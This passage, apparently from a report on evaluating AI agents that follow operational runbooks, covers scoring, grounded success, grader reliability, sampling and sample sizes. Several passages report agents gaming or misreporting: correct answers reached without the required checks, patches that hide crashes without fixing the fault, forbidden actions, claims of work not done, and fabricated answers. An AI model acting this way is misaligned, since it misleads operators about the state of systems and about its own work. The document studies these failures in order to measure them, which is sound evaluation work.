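Li and colleagues' web tasks show how much a bad answer can lower an agent's score, although they weren't designed to test this. The simulated users contradicted the original task in 9% of their answers. Runs with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. When the researchers required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its average score on the users' own requests fell only slightly, from 0.434 to 0.421. On original instructions to change something, which had no missing information, its score fell from 0.583 to 0.472. In the runs that newly failed, the simulated user had invented a constraint, such as a year for which the website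 had no data, and the agent followed it.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) lets an agent attach a default to its question and use it if nobody answers within a set time. This works well for a step that is easy to reverse. For the orders database, a better default may be to leave the database alone and call a second engineer, although customers can't place orders in the meantime. The runbook's author is better placed than the agent to weigh this trade-off in advance, and could write a default into each judgement step.

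Evaluators could test all this by running the same incident with different responses from the engineer.

| Engineer's response | What a good agent does |
|---|---|
| Correct, at once | Follows the answer |
| Correct, after 20 minutes | Does other safe work while it waits |
| "I don't know" | Asks someone else and passes on the evidence so far |
| Plausible but wrong | Points out the conflicting evidence before it acts |
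| None | Uses the runbook's default, or changes nothing and escalates |

The engineer's wrong answer should conflict with something the agent can check, such as a server name in the incident report. Otherwise the test would penalise an agent for reasonably trusting the engineer. The test also needs a version of the incident in which the runbook covers every decision, so that evaluators can count the agent's unnecessary questions.

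## How should a run be scored when the final answer is not enough?

StepFly's evaluators checked the sequence of steps as well as the conclusion, but many tests of procedures score only the final answer. An agent can get that answer right without making the checks the procedure requires, and a judgement step may have no single right answer to compare with.

### Right answers without the checks

Schabert and Peters looked for skipped checks in 15,475 runs of four open-weight models on 13 SOP-Bench procedures. In half of the runs, the agent received the whole procedure at once. In the rest, a server released one step at a time and waited for the agent to report a result before releasing the next.

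They measured process adherence by comparing the tools that an agent called with those that the case required:

coverage = expected tools that the agent called / all expected tools

A run is adherent if its coverage is at least one half. A grounded success is an adherent run with a correct answer, and the grounded success rate is the share of all runs that are grounded successes.

Correct and grounded answers differed most on "know your business", a procedure for vetting companies. Each model attempted 90 cases each way.

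| Model | Correct, whole procedure | Of these, not grounded | Correct, one step at a time | Of these, not grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 50 | 22 | 39 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 | 36 | 35 | 0 |
| GLM 5 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71 | 34 | 54 | 0 |

With the whole procedure, 31–49% of correct answers were not grounded, depending on the model. The paper's introduction describes these as answers produced without a single verification tool, but the count also includes runs that called some of the tools, though fewer than half.

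Scored only on its answers, DeepSeek did far worse one step at a time, with 39% correct instead of 81%, but the number of grounded successes hardly changed, from 37 to 35. Across the four models, correct answers fell from 259 to 178, while grounded successes rose from 147 to 175.

Oddly, agents got fewer answers right when they made more of the checks. Perhaps the case data reveal answers that the tools don't reliably lead to, in which case a flaw in the test would partly explain the result.

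SOP-Bench's warehouse procedure has a fault of this kind. The reply from its faulty barcode tool, described earlier, contradicts the recorded answer in 62 of 150 cases, so the test marks faithful execution wrong in 41% of cases. DeepSeek scored 57% when given the whole procedure, because it took the barcode result from the case data instead of from the tool. When given one step at a time, it followed the procedure and scored only 45%. Schabert and Peters left this procedure out of their main results. If agents make every check in many runs and still get the answer wrong, evaluators should look for a fault in the guide or the test before blaming the agents.

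Clearer procedures can also make shortcuts easier. After the SOP-Bench rewrite described earlier, the share of DeepSeek's correct answers that were not grounded rose from 0.3% to 5.1%, apparently because the model could infer some answers without calling tools. Evaluators who rewrite their guides before a test therefore have more reason to check how the agent reached its answers.

### Releasing one step at a time

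The table gives the overall results for 12 procedures. It omits video annotation, which has too many branches for the coverage measure to work.

| Model | Adherent runs (%) | Grounded success (%) | Change in all correct answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76 → 95 | 61.0 → 67.5 | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86 → 97 | 78.6 → 79.0 | −2.5 |
| GLM 5 | 92 → 99 | 84.8 → 82.0 | −2.9 grounded, −4.7 overall |
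| Kimi K2.5 | 95 → 99 | 85.5 → 83.8 | −3.8 |

Adherence rose for every model, partly because the design stops an agent from reaching the end without going through the steps. Only the smallest model had a clear gain in grounded success. About two thirds of that gain came from cases it had previously got right by a shortcut, and the overall rise in its correct answers could be due to chance. The three larger models became slightly less accurate. Each run also cost two to three times as much.

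Whether the larger models followed the procedures more closely depends on the threshold for counting a run as adherent. If a run has to call every expected tool, releasing one step at a time lowers adherence from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5.

Coverage is a lenient measure even at the higher threshold, because it compares only the names of tools. An agent could call half of the tools in the wrong order, ask for last week's data and ignore every reply, and the run would still count as adherent. Schabert and Peters tried to build a stricter measure, but SOP-Bench has no list of the tools that each case requires. They inferred the list from correct runs instead, first from runs where the agent was given the whole procedure and then from runs where it was given one step at a time. Each time, the method that had supplied the runs looked better than the other.

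A team that tests its own runbooks can avoid this problem by having engineers list the necessary checks for each incident before any agent runs. The list should include what each query must cover, such as the hour before the incident.

### Why shortcuts may fail on new procedures

A shortcut works only while the pattern behind it holds. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) describes a fault-diagnosis model that named the component with the most abnormal measurements in 72% of its first-choice answers. The model was right in 83% of incidents where that component was the cause, and in none of the others.

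If the most abnormal component were the cause in 90% of a test's incidents, this model would score about 75% (0.90 × 0.83). If that were true of only 40% of incidents in a new set, the model would score about 33%, and a team could not have predicted the drop from the first score.

The same study found that a small language model often copied its answer from a worked example. When the example had the same cause as the new incident, the share of correct answers rose from 16% to 56%. The share was only 21% when the researchers hid the component names in the example, so most of the gain had come from the names. When the example had a different cause, 9% of answers were correct and 44% repeated the example's cause. Guides often include a past incident as an example, and an agent could copy from it in the same way.

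Some newer tests of diagnosis therefore grade the evidence too. *DataTrace* (2026) checks whether an agent inspected the records that its diagnosis depends on. It cites an earlier test, OpenRCA 2.0, in which many correct diagnoses lacked that support. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides 754 cloud computing cases for assessing the investigation as well as the final diagnosis.

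Evaluators can also expose a shortcut by changing the fact that a skipped check would have revealed. For example, an agent following the availability guide might blame the upstream service without checking for recent deployments. Evaluators could rerun the incident with a healthy upstream service and a faulty deployment as the real cause. If the agent still blames the upstream service, it was relying on a shortcut. If it finds the deployment, it may have a sound method that the list of expected tools didn't allow for.

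### When another route is legitimate

Engineers sometimes have good reason to depart from a guide. For example, if the upstream team has already announced an outage that explains the errors, an engineer may go straight to the transfer. A strict comparison with the guide would mark this as a failure.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found evidence for checking the steps an agent takes, and for being careful about how to check them. They used τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers under written company rules. A model reviewed each run for six kinds of violation by the agent, such as taking a forbidden action, misstating a rule or claiming to have done something it hadn't. Runs with any violation no longer counted as successes.

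| Model | Retail, usual score (%) | Retail, no violations (%) | Airline, usual score (%) | Airline, no violations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79 | 58 | 60 | 44 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61 | 27 | 48 | 30 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68 | 16 | 40 | 9 |

Between 27% and 78% of the apparent successes involved a violation, depending on the model and the business. On retail tasks, Mistral scored higher than Kimi by the usual measure but lower once violations counted. The rule is severe, however, because it disqualifies a run for misquoting a refund policy just as it does for cancelling the wrong order.

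The researchers read all 131 airline runs that the reviewing model, GPT-5, had disqualified, and agreed with it on about 94–95% of them. This is good evidence that the violations were real, but it doesn't show how many GPT-5 missed. GPT-5 was also one of the agents being tested.

Reading the runs also exposed faults in τ-bench. Some task definitions left out legitimate ways to help the customer. In some cases, a detailed check accepted one of these omitted solutions, but a cruder check failed the agent for making any change to the database.

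It helps to separate runbook steps that gather evidence from steps that are obligations. "Look for recent deployments" gathers evidence, so an agent should pass if it establishes the same fact from another reliable source. "Get the manager's approval before switching databases" is an obligation, so an agent should pass only if it gets that approval first. Evaluators could record what each evidence step must establish and the point by which each obligation must be met. StepFly's rule is stricter and may have failed some sound runs.

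### Checking the repaired system

The state of the system is better evidence of whether a repair worked than the agent's report. *Executable Ground Truth*, by Dhatri C and Yashwanth, applies this principle in a test called TraceRoot. The agent reads a service's logs and edits the faulty source file. A program then tries to reproduce the original failure end to end to check whether the patch prevents it, so no model has to judge the agent's account.

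Of the six models, the three that reason before answering repaired every incident. The other three repaired one each, mostly because they never finished. A grader that read only the reports would have missed this kind of failure.

TraceRoot has only five incidents, too few for precise success rates. The 95% interval is 57–100% for a model that repairs all five and 4–62% for a model that repairs one. The test also can't separate the three models with perfect scores. *MicroRemed* (2025) applies the same idea to operations by running the model's repair script on a live system and then checking the system's status.

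A repair can pass a state check without removing the cause of the failure. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), a test on crashes in the core of an operating system, some patches left the fault in place and stopped the crash only by making the code return before it reached the failing check. Similarly, restarting a service with a memory leak will restore it for a few hours.

Waiting to see whether the fault comes back is useful but not conclusive. *Linglong Agent Service* (2026) points out that a fault may stay away because nothing has triggered it, and that a patch can pass its test while the live program continues to run the old code from memory. A thorough evaluator would therefore examine the live service under heavy load, look for lost or duplicated data, and repeat these checks some hours later. None of these checks would reveal that the agent had skipped a required approval, so evaluators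 still need the record of its actions.

### Passing the tests and satisfying an expert

Automatic checks can also pass work that an expert would send back. *Research Update* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to use. Most lacked adequate tests or documentation. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of the four that had passed. This was a small study of one model, now old, on projects with unusually high standards.

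A larger study followed in METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by five models without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them.

METR treated that 68% as the most any author could expect, and divided each model's approval rate by it. A model with 34% approval would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, so the gap may come as much from having no chance to revise as from a lack of ability. All five models are at least a year old.

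The human baseline is uncertain. With 47 patches, the 95% interval around 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, so the adjusted score in the example could be from 43% to 63%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

Runbook evaluators could use the same method. They would mix past decisions by engineers with the agent's, remove the names and have other engineers review them all. If the reviewers approve 70% of their colleagues' decisions, an agent with 65% approval is doing almost as well as the staff.

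### Four ways to score a judgement step

Suppose errors rise slightly after a new release, and the guide leaves the decision to the engineer. Rolling back interrupts customers for 20 minutes, while waiting does no harm if the errors settle by themselves. Of five experienced engineers, three would roll back and two would wait.

The table shows how four methods would score an agent's choice. It assumes all five engineers consider both options acceptable. In the last row, the errors settle by themselves 70% of the time and otherwise cause 100 minutes of disruption, though nobody knows these odds at the time.

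| Method | Agent rolls back | Agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| Expert majority | 1 | 0 |
| Range of acceptable actions | 1 | 1 |
| Blind comparison with an engineer's decision | 0.54 on average | 0.44 on average |
| Later consequences | 20 minutes lost every time | Nothing lost 70% of the time, 100 minutes otherwise |

**Scoring by expert majority** is the simplest rule, but it treats a narrow vote as a right answer. If 60% of all the company's engineers would roll back, a different panel of five has a 32% chance of favouring waiting, which would give the same agent the opposite score.

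Medicine offers better evidence here than operations does, because medical specialists vote on unsettled questions. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* (Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda, 2026) tested four models on 81 questions on which 61–69 breast cancer experts had voted. Each model chose the experts' most popular answer 54–64% of the time. This rate was below 50% where the experts were divided and 75–100% where they were nearly unanimous.

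One of the researchers, an oncologist, then reviewed the 40 questions on which at least two of the models disagreed with the panel. The models' reasoning was worse than the panel's on 18 of these and defensible on 14. On the other eight, the models chose an option that fitted the evidence and the panel may have undervalued. By this one reviewer's judgement, majority scoring would have penalised reasonable answers on 22 of the 40 questions.

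Disagreement with the majority of experts can still signal a safety problem. In *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication*, 68 of 160 chatbot answers differed from the experts' majority view, and 49 of those 68 raised a safety concern.

To establish the range of acceptable actions, each engineer marks every option that a competent colleague could reasonably choose. If five engineers split three to two on the best option, these marks show, as the vote alone cannot, whether all five would accept either option or each side thinks the other's choice is a mistake.

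Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* by comparing ways to choose a model to grade toxic comments. The usual method requires each human rater to pick one answer, even when two seem reasonable. It selected a grader that performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers.

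A wide range of acceptable answers can be too easy to satisfy. When Oseledchyk and colleagues accepted either of the panel's two favourite answers on the 66 questions with at least three options, the models' scores rose to 77–89%. But a random guess on a three-option question would match one of the top two 67% of the time. In the rollback example, accepting both choices means that the step can't distinguish a good agent from one that chooses at random. The test needs incidents with tempting but unacceptable options, such as restarting every server at once.

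**Blind comparison.** A reviewer sees the agent's decision and an engineer's, both unlabelled, and picks the better one or calls a tie, which scores 0.5. In the example, suppose the agent is compared with one of the five engineers at random and all five review. They call a tie when the decisions match and otherwise prefer the one they made themselves. An agent that rolls back then averages 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.54, and an agent that waits averages 0.44. These scores reflect the engineers' divided opinion much better than 1 and 0 do, but detecting a ten-point difference takes many incidents.

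This method also lets reviewers assess the reasons for a decision. OpenAI used it in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), where experts compared unlabelled documents by models and by professionals for work from 44 occupations. Each comparison took over an hour. The experts could sometimes guess the author from the writing style, so a runbook test should put every decision into the same short format.

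**Later consequences.** Luck heavily affects what happens after a decision, even though this seems the most objective test. With the odds in the table, waiting loses 30 minutes on average, so rolling back is the better policy. But a scorer who judged each incident by its own outcome would approve of waiting in 70% of them. A live test system is more useful than a replay because evaluators can plant the same fault many times, try both options and compare the average results.

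The range of acceptable actions is usually the best basis for a pass mark, provided that evaluators also publish the engineers' votes. If the engineers disagree and each side rejects the other's choice, the agent should pass only if it leaves the decision to a person. Blind comparison suits a smaller sample of important decisions, where the quality of the reasoning matters enough to justify the reviewers' time.

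### How reliable are the graders?

Patwardhan and colleagues measured how often two graders agreed. They scored each comparison as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 for the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two scores, H₁ and H₂, is the average of

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

By this measure, two human experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. Two people who scored at random, with the same mix of scores, would agree at least 50% of the time. Measured from 50%, the grader's agreement with the experts was only about three quarters of their agreement with each other. The grader was also weaker on work by OpenAI's more capable models. It was built on GPT-5, and models often favour their own output.

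How often graders agree depends greatly on what they have to decide. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* first asked two models to sort 216 runs into kinds of behaviour, such as losing track of the goal. The models agreed on 67% of the runs, with a kappa of 0.58. When the same models compared final answers with a known right answer, they agreed on 94%, with a kappa of 0.91.

An early version of that study's monitor asked a model whether an agent's answer was fabricated, without giving the model the right answer. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct, so a model evidently judges answers poorly when it can't verify them.

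A model grader can also give the same response different ratings. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had models rate each response ten times, and at least a fifth of the ratings differed from the model's most common rating for that response. Averaging repeated ratings would reduce this noise, but it wouldn't correct a consistent bias.

The remedy is to have a model judge as little as possible. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a broad test of professional work, uses ordinary code for grading where possible. Where only a model can grade, it answers narrow yes-or-no questions about specific evidence, and code adds up the answers. In the rollback example, code could check the log for whether the agent looked at the error rate before it acted. A model could answer a single question, such as whether the agent's message to the engineer mentioned the 20-minute interruption.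 Engineers would grade a sample of the same runs to measure how often the model gets that question wrong.

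## How should procedures be sampled and results weighted?

Even a perfect scoring rule measures only how well an agent did on the procedures in the test. A claim about other procedures also requires a defined population of procedures, a known rule for sampling from it, and similarity between the tested and untested procedures in the properties that affect success.

Suppose a company has 2,000 runbooks and tests an agent on 100 of them. If the evaluators draw the 100 at random, the sample will resemble the whole collection within a margin they can calculate, even in characteristics they didn't think to check. If they take the 100 busiest, they can extend the result to the other 1,900 only by assuming the two groups are alike. StepFly's 94% has the same weakness because its evaluators chose guides by frequency of use and data source.

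### Threats and licences

Campbell and Stanley asked in 1963 which populations, settings, treatments and measurements an experimental result extends to. For a runbook test, these correspond to the procedures, the company's systems, the version of the agent and the scoring rule. Later work, including a 2002 textbook by Shadish, Cook and Campbell, discusses threats to external validity, or ways a result may fail to carry over.

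Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, object that this literature rarely explains when a result does carry over. They call the necessary assumptions "licenses to transport", and suggest that researchers prefer to list threats because this looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism. Mao and colleagues list threats when they warn about specialised, dependent and judgement-heavy guides. They identify where the 94% might not hold, but not what would have to be true for it to hold. Their list is still useful because evaluators can sample procedures by each of these properties.

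Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of a trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect at each age. New York's population is older, so the average effect there may differ. If the effect at any given age is the same in both cities, researchers can take the Los Angeles result for each age group and weight it by that group's share of New York's population. For runbooks, the equivalent formula is

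S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

where S is overall success, each s is the success rate in one stratum (a group of similar procedures), and each w is that stratum's share of the work. The weights add up to 1. For example, suppose an agent succeeds on 94% of incidents with standard guides and 60% with difficult ones. At a company where 90% of incidents have standard guides, overall success is 90.6%. At one where only half do, it is 77%.

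The formula fails if the strata are wrong. In a second version of the example, the researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. Skill doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment, but it is correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers acquire the skill younger, people with the same skill in the two cities will differ in age and respond differently, so weighting by skill gives the wrong answer.

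Grouping guides by frequency of use could mislead evaluators in the same way. Frequency probably affects an agent's success mainly because engineers find and correct errors in the guides they use most. At a company where nobody corrects the guides, a frequently used guide may be as faulty as a rarely used one, and success rates measured on frequently used guides elsewhere won't apply. Evaluators should therefore define strata by properties that plausibly cause failure, such as unclear text or an unreliable supplier.

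### Measuring what makes scores vary

Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963, divides the variation in a set of scores among its sources, called facets. The facets of a runbook test include the procedure, the incident, the run and the grader. Researchers first estimate how much each facet contributes, then use the estimates to predict how reliable a test of a different size would be. The main measure is

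G = V(system) / [V(system) + V(error)]

where V(system) is the variance due to lasting differences between the systems under test, and V(error) is the variance that would change their relative positions in another version of the test.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied this to five language models, four scaffolds and four safety benchmarks. G was only 0.25, mostly because the models' relative positions depended on the benchmark. The study predicted that using eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks would raise G to 0.51. With only five models, the estimate of G is very imprecise (95% interval 0 to 0.88), but the large model-by-benchmark effect is still a good reason not to rely on one kind of test.

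The theory can't measure the effect of anything that a test holds constant. Engineers had revised every guide in StepFly's test, and every guide used common data sources, so no analysis of the test's 80 incidents can show how much either condition mattered.

### When part of the work is untested

The weighting formula needs a success rate for every stratum. If one is missing, evaluators can still calculate the lowest and highest values that overall success could take. Here is an invented example:

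| Stratum | Share of incidents | Share of total severity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, standard guides | 70% | 40% | 94% |
| All other guides | 30% | 60% | Unknown |

If the agent fails every incident in the untested stratum, overall success is 0.70 × 0.94, or 65.8%. If it succeeds in all of them, overall success is 95.8%. Weighted by severity, the range is 37.6% to 97.6%, so an agent with a 94% test score could be failing more than half of the company's incidents by severity weight.

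The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind for surveys with missing answers. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, explains them with a study of homeless people. Researchers want to know what share have a home six months later, but can find only some of them. At one extreme all the missing people have homes, and at the other none do. The width of the range equals the share of people who are missing, so interviewing more people won't narrow it if the same share can't be found. Likewise, replaying thousands more incidents with the company's standard guides would leave the range in the example 30 points wide.

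Statisticians have long complained that such bounds are too cautious. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that William Cochran tried them for surveys in 1953 and gave them up for this reason. To address this, Molinari starts with the widest range and then shows how each added assumption changes it.

| What the company assumes or learns | Overall success |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the untested guides | 65.8% to 95.8% |
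| The agent does no better on them than on standard guides | 65.8% to 94.0% |
| It also succeeds on at least half of them | 80.8% to 94.0% |
| No assumptions, but a test of guides with another 20% of incidents finds 70% success | 79.8% to 89.8% |

Readers can reject any assumption they find implausible. Even the assumption that agents do no better on unusual guides could be wrong, since some did well on SOP-Bench's aircraft inspections. The last row is more convincing because it is based on a test, and it also gives the narrowest range.

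Working backwards from a target success rate can help. In the example, to reach 90% overall, the agent would need to succeed with 80.7% of incidents in the untested stratum, or 87.3% when weighted by severity. An engineer who knows the guides in that stratum may be able to judge whether that is realistic.

These ranges treat the 94% as exact. If the true rate for standard guides could be from 83% to 98%, as the earlier calculation for StepFly suggested under moderate clustering, the range weighted by number of incidents widens to 58.1% to 98.6%. The severity-weighted figures also assume that, on standard guides, the incidents the agent fails are no more severe than those it resolves. If the 6% it fails include the worst outages, the lower limit should be below 37.6%.

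### Which weights?

The right weights depend on the question. A manager who wants to know how much work an agent will save should weight results by number of incidents. Someone deciding whether to let the agent use every runbook might give each runbook equal weight, and a company worried about outages should weight by severity. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) criticises AI benchmarks for weighting tasks equally when few users have such an even mix, and recommends weighting by actual use and stakes.

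Changing the weights can change scores without changing rankings. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) applied three sets of weights to results from MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. The leading model scored 79.7% with equal weight for each subject, 79.6% with equal weight for each question and 77.6% with extra weight for science and mathematics, and the models ranked the same each time. Reweighting runbook strata could change scores more, because an agent may be much worse at handling a supplier's outage than at querying logs.

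Severity weights also involve a value judgement, such as how many brief slowdowns are as bad as one lost payment. The company should choose its weights before it sees the results and publish the unweighted results too. Some failures shouldn't go into an average. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, treats certain errors as red lines that good performance elsewhere can't offset. A runbook test could treat duplicate payments and unapproved deletions as red lines.

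### Drawing the sample

Random sampling is uncommon in AI evaluation. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their tasks, while 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to obtain and 27.0% did so in part. The review gives the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on that exam won't predict how it handles harder numbers. Similarly, scores on runbooks chosen because they are easy to automate won't predict performance on runbooks that are harder to automate.

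Bean and colleagues recommend random sampling or stratified sampling, in which evaluators divide the population into groups and draw at random from each. Runbooks can be divided into eight groups, or cells, according to whether each of the three difficulties that Mao and colleagues identified is present.

| Specialised | External dependency | Judgement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Find the most common error in the company's logs |
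| Yes | No | No | Decode one manufacturer's router alarms |
| No | Yes | No | Check a supplier's system for a missing delivery |
| No | No | Yes | Decide whether a small rise in errors justifies a rollback |
| Yes | Yes | No | Match a bank's payment messages to the company's records |
| Yes | No | Yes | Decide whether to rebuild a rare type of database |
| No | Yes | Yes | Wait for a cloud provider to recover, or move customers elsewhere |
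| Yes | Yes | Yes | Decide whether to resend a payment the bank may have made |

The sample should balance combinations of properties, not just each property separately. A sample of 120 runbooks could include 60 specialised ones and 60 with external dependencies, but these might be the same 60, and then nobody could tell which property caused the failures. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), a study of how agents adapt to unexpected changes, avoided this problem by sampling from combinations of five properties.

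Crossing the properties also shows whether they interact. An agent that can't reach a supplier's system may report the problem and stop. If the same step calls for a decision, the agent might go ahead without the missing evidence. Suppose it succeeds on 94% of runbooks with neither difficulty, 84% with only an external dependency, 84% with only a judgement step and 50% with both. The interaction is

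(50 − 84) − (84 − 94) = −24 points

Testing the two difficulties separately would have suggested about 74% success on tasks with both. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) planned a comparison of this kind before its main experiment, which crossed five properties of simulated workflows in 192 combinations. Simulation made that many combinations practical, but a company using real runbooks will struggle to find enough of them for even eight.

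Some cells will be rare, so the evaluators should guarantee each one a minimum number of runbooks. *CoEval* (2026), a tool for building custom benchmarks, sets this minimum by dividing the total number of test items by the number of cells, then publishes the actual counts. With 120 runbooks, each of the eight cells would get 15. If runbooks with all three difficulties account for 2% of incidents but 12.5% of this sample, a simple average would count them about six times too heavily. The evaluators therefore have to weight each cell's results by its share of incidents when they calculate overall success.

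Two engineers should classify the runbooks before any agent runs, so that the results can't influence which cell a runbook goes into. A company with thousands of runbooks can classify a random sample of several hundred to estimate the weights, then search for more examples of the rare types.

Choosing the runbooks most likely to cause trouble is a good way to find bugs with few tests, but the success rate on those runbooks would be too low as an estimate for ordinary work. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compared ways of selecting a fifth of the tasks in ten agent benchmarks. One method, which used a language model to choose the tasks, found more failures than random selection on all ten benchmarks.

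### Keeping whole teams and procedures out of development

Developers improve an agent by studying its failures, so they can't use the same cases to measure how well it handles new ones. Reynolds argues that the cases they hold back should match the claim they want to make.

| Claim | What to keep out of development |
|---|---|
| The agent will handle new incidents with the same runbooks | Later incidents |
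| It will handle new runbooks from the same teams | Whole runbooks, with all their incidents |
| It will handle new teams' runbooks | Whole teams |
| It will cope with a new kind of tool failure | Every example of that kind |

Developers who see one incident for a runbook may correct a query that every other incident with that runbook also needs. Splitting incidents at random between development and test sets would therefore make the agent look better at new runbooks than it is. Runbooks from the same team create a similar problem because they often share databases, wording and unwritten habits.

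A company with twelve teams that holds out four for testing has only four independent examples of how the agent handles a new team, however many incidents those teams supply. Once the developers use those teams' results to change the agent, they need other teams for the next test.

### How many procedures, and how many runs?

Suppose a company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that an agent fails less than 5% of the time. If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance that n independent runs would all succeed is

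0.95ⁿ

If runs are independent, an agent that fails 5% of the time has a 5.1% chance of completing 58 runs without a failure and a 4.8% chance of completing 59. A company therefore needs to see at least 59 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence.

A good agent could fail this test. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would still fail at least once in 59 runs about 45% of the time. The company can reduce this risk by planning a larger test that allows a few failures.

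| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that an agent with a 1% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

The evaluators must choose the row in advance. If they start with 59 runs and extend the test whenever it fails, a bad agent gets several chances to pass.

The 59 runs must be independent. To assess one runbook, the company needs 59 separate incidents that use it. For a claim about runbooks in general, it needs 59 runbooks drawn at random, with one incident each. Passing the same incident 59 times shows only that the agent is reliable on that incident. To make the 5% claim separately for each of the eight cells, the company would need 472 runbooks, which few companies could supply.

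Even after 200 successes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence. Reynolds works through an invented test of legal memos in which a firm will tolerate defects in fewer than 3%. With one defect in 200 memos, the upper limit is 2.35%, so the firm can accept the system for that kind of work. With two, the limit is 3.11% and the result is inconclusive. Another kind of request has 18 defects in 200, and the firm rejects the system for it. Combining the groups with 1 and 18 defects would give a defect rate of 4.75%, when the observed rates are 0.5% and 9%.

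A smaller sample can still help the company compare types of runbook. If an agent succeeds on 12 of the 15 runbooks in a cell, the 95% interval for that cell's success rate runs from 55% to 93%. But each of the three properties divides the full 120 runbooks into two groups of 60, so the test can estimate a property's average effect to within about 14 points if overall success is near 80%. The margin for an interaction between two properties is wider, at about 29 points, so the test could easily miss the 24-point interaction above. Halving that margin would take four times as many runbooks.

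Evaluators with a fixed budget also have to choose between adding procedures and repeating runs. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off with 16 models on 99 programming problems. Each model attempted each problem five times with each of two prompts. About 80% of the problems gave the same result in all five attempts, so repeating them added little. For the median model, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%. Treating every attempt as a separate problem made the interval about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems.

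They give a formula for the best number of runs per problem:

R = √[(V(within) / V(between)) × (cost of a new problem / cost of a run)]

V(within) is the variance between runs on the same problem, and V(between) is the variance between problems. In their data, V(within) was about 0.28 times V(between). If a new problem costs 100 times as much as a run, the best number of runs per problem is therefore about five. The ratio comes from programming problems at one randomness setting, so evaluators should estimate their own from a pilot. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per problem were enough.

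The same formula can set the number of incidents per runbook. If results within a runbook have a correlation of 0.2, the variance within runbooks is four times the variance between them. When adding a runbook takes nine times as much effort as adding an incident, six incidents per runbook is best. StepFly's average of 5.3 incidents per guide would be about right if a new guide took seven times as much effort as a new incident, which is plausible because engineers had to rewrite each guide. The test's main weakness was therefore its narrow choice of guides rather than the split between guides and incidents.

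*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that if a model grades the runs and tends to favour one agent, adding more procedures to the test doesn't remove that bias. To reduce it, evaluators need more graders or grading by code.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can adapt a result to their own runbooks only if they know how the evaluators obtained it.

| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Exclusions | The number of procedures and incidents removed at each stage, with the reason |
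| Edits | The original and revised texts, or a count of changes by type, and the hours spent |
| Results by stratum | The number of procedures, incidents and runs in each, with successes and margins of error |
| Escalations | How many were necessary, how many were avoidable, and who answered |
| Unfinished runs | Crashes, timeouts and runs that reached a cost limit |
| Setup | Versions of the model and tools, permissions, and limits on time and tokens |

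The exclusions determine how much of the work is untested. Mao and colleagues don't say how many guides or incidents their rule about data sources removed. Without those counts, nobody can calculate a range for Microsoft like the one in the example above.

How evaluators count escalations can change the headline success rate. Suppose an agent finishes 80 of 100 runs correctly without help, rightly calls an engineer in 12, calls one unnecessarily in 3 and gets 5 wrong. Its success rate is 80% if only unaided successes count, 92% if necessary escalations count too, and 94% if every run with an escalation is left out. All three figures are defensible as long as the evaluators explain which one they use.

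Leaving out unfinished runs can also overstate how often an agent succeeds. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), the share of runs that finished ranged from 61.7% to 95.3% across four tasks, and the study calculated its other results only from finished runs. For example, an agent that finished 62% of its runs and got 90% of those right would have succeeded in only 56% of all runs. The study published both the completion rates and the results for finished runs, so readers can calculate success across all runs.

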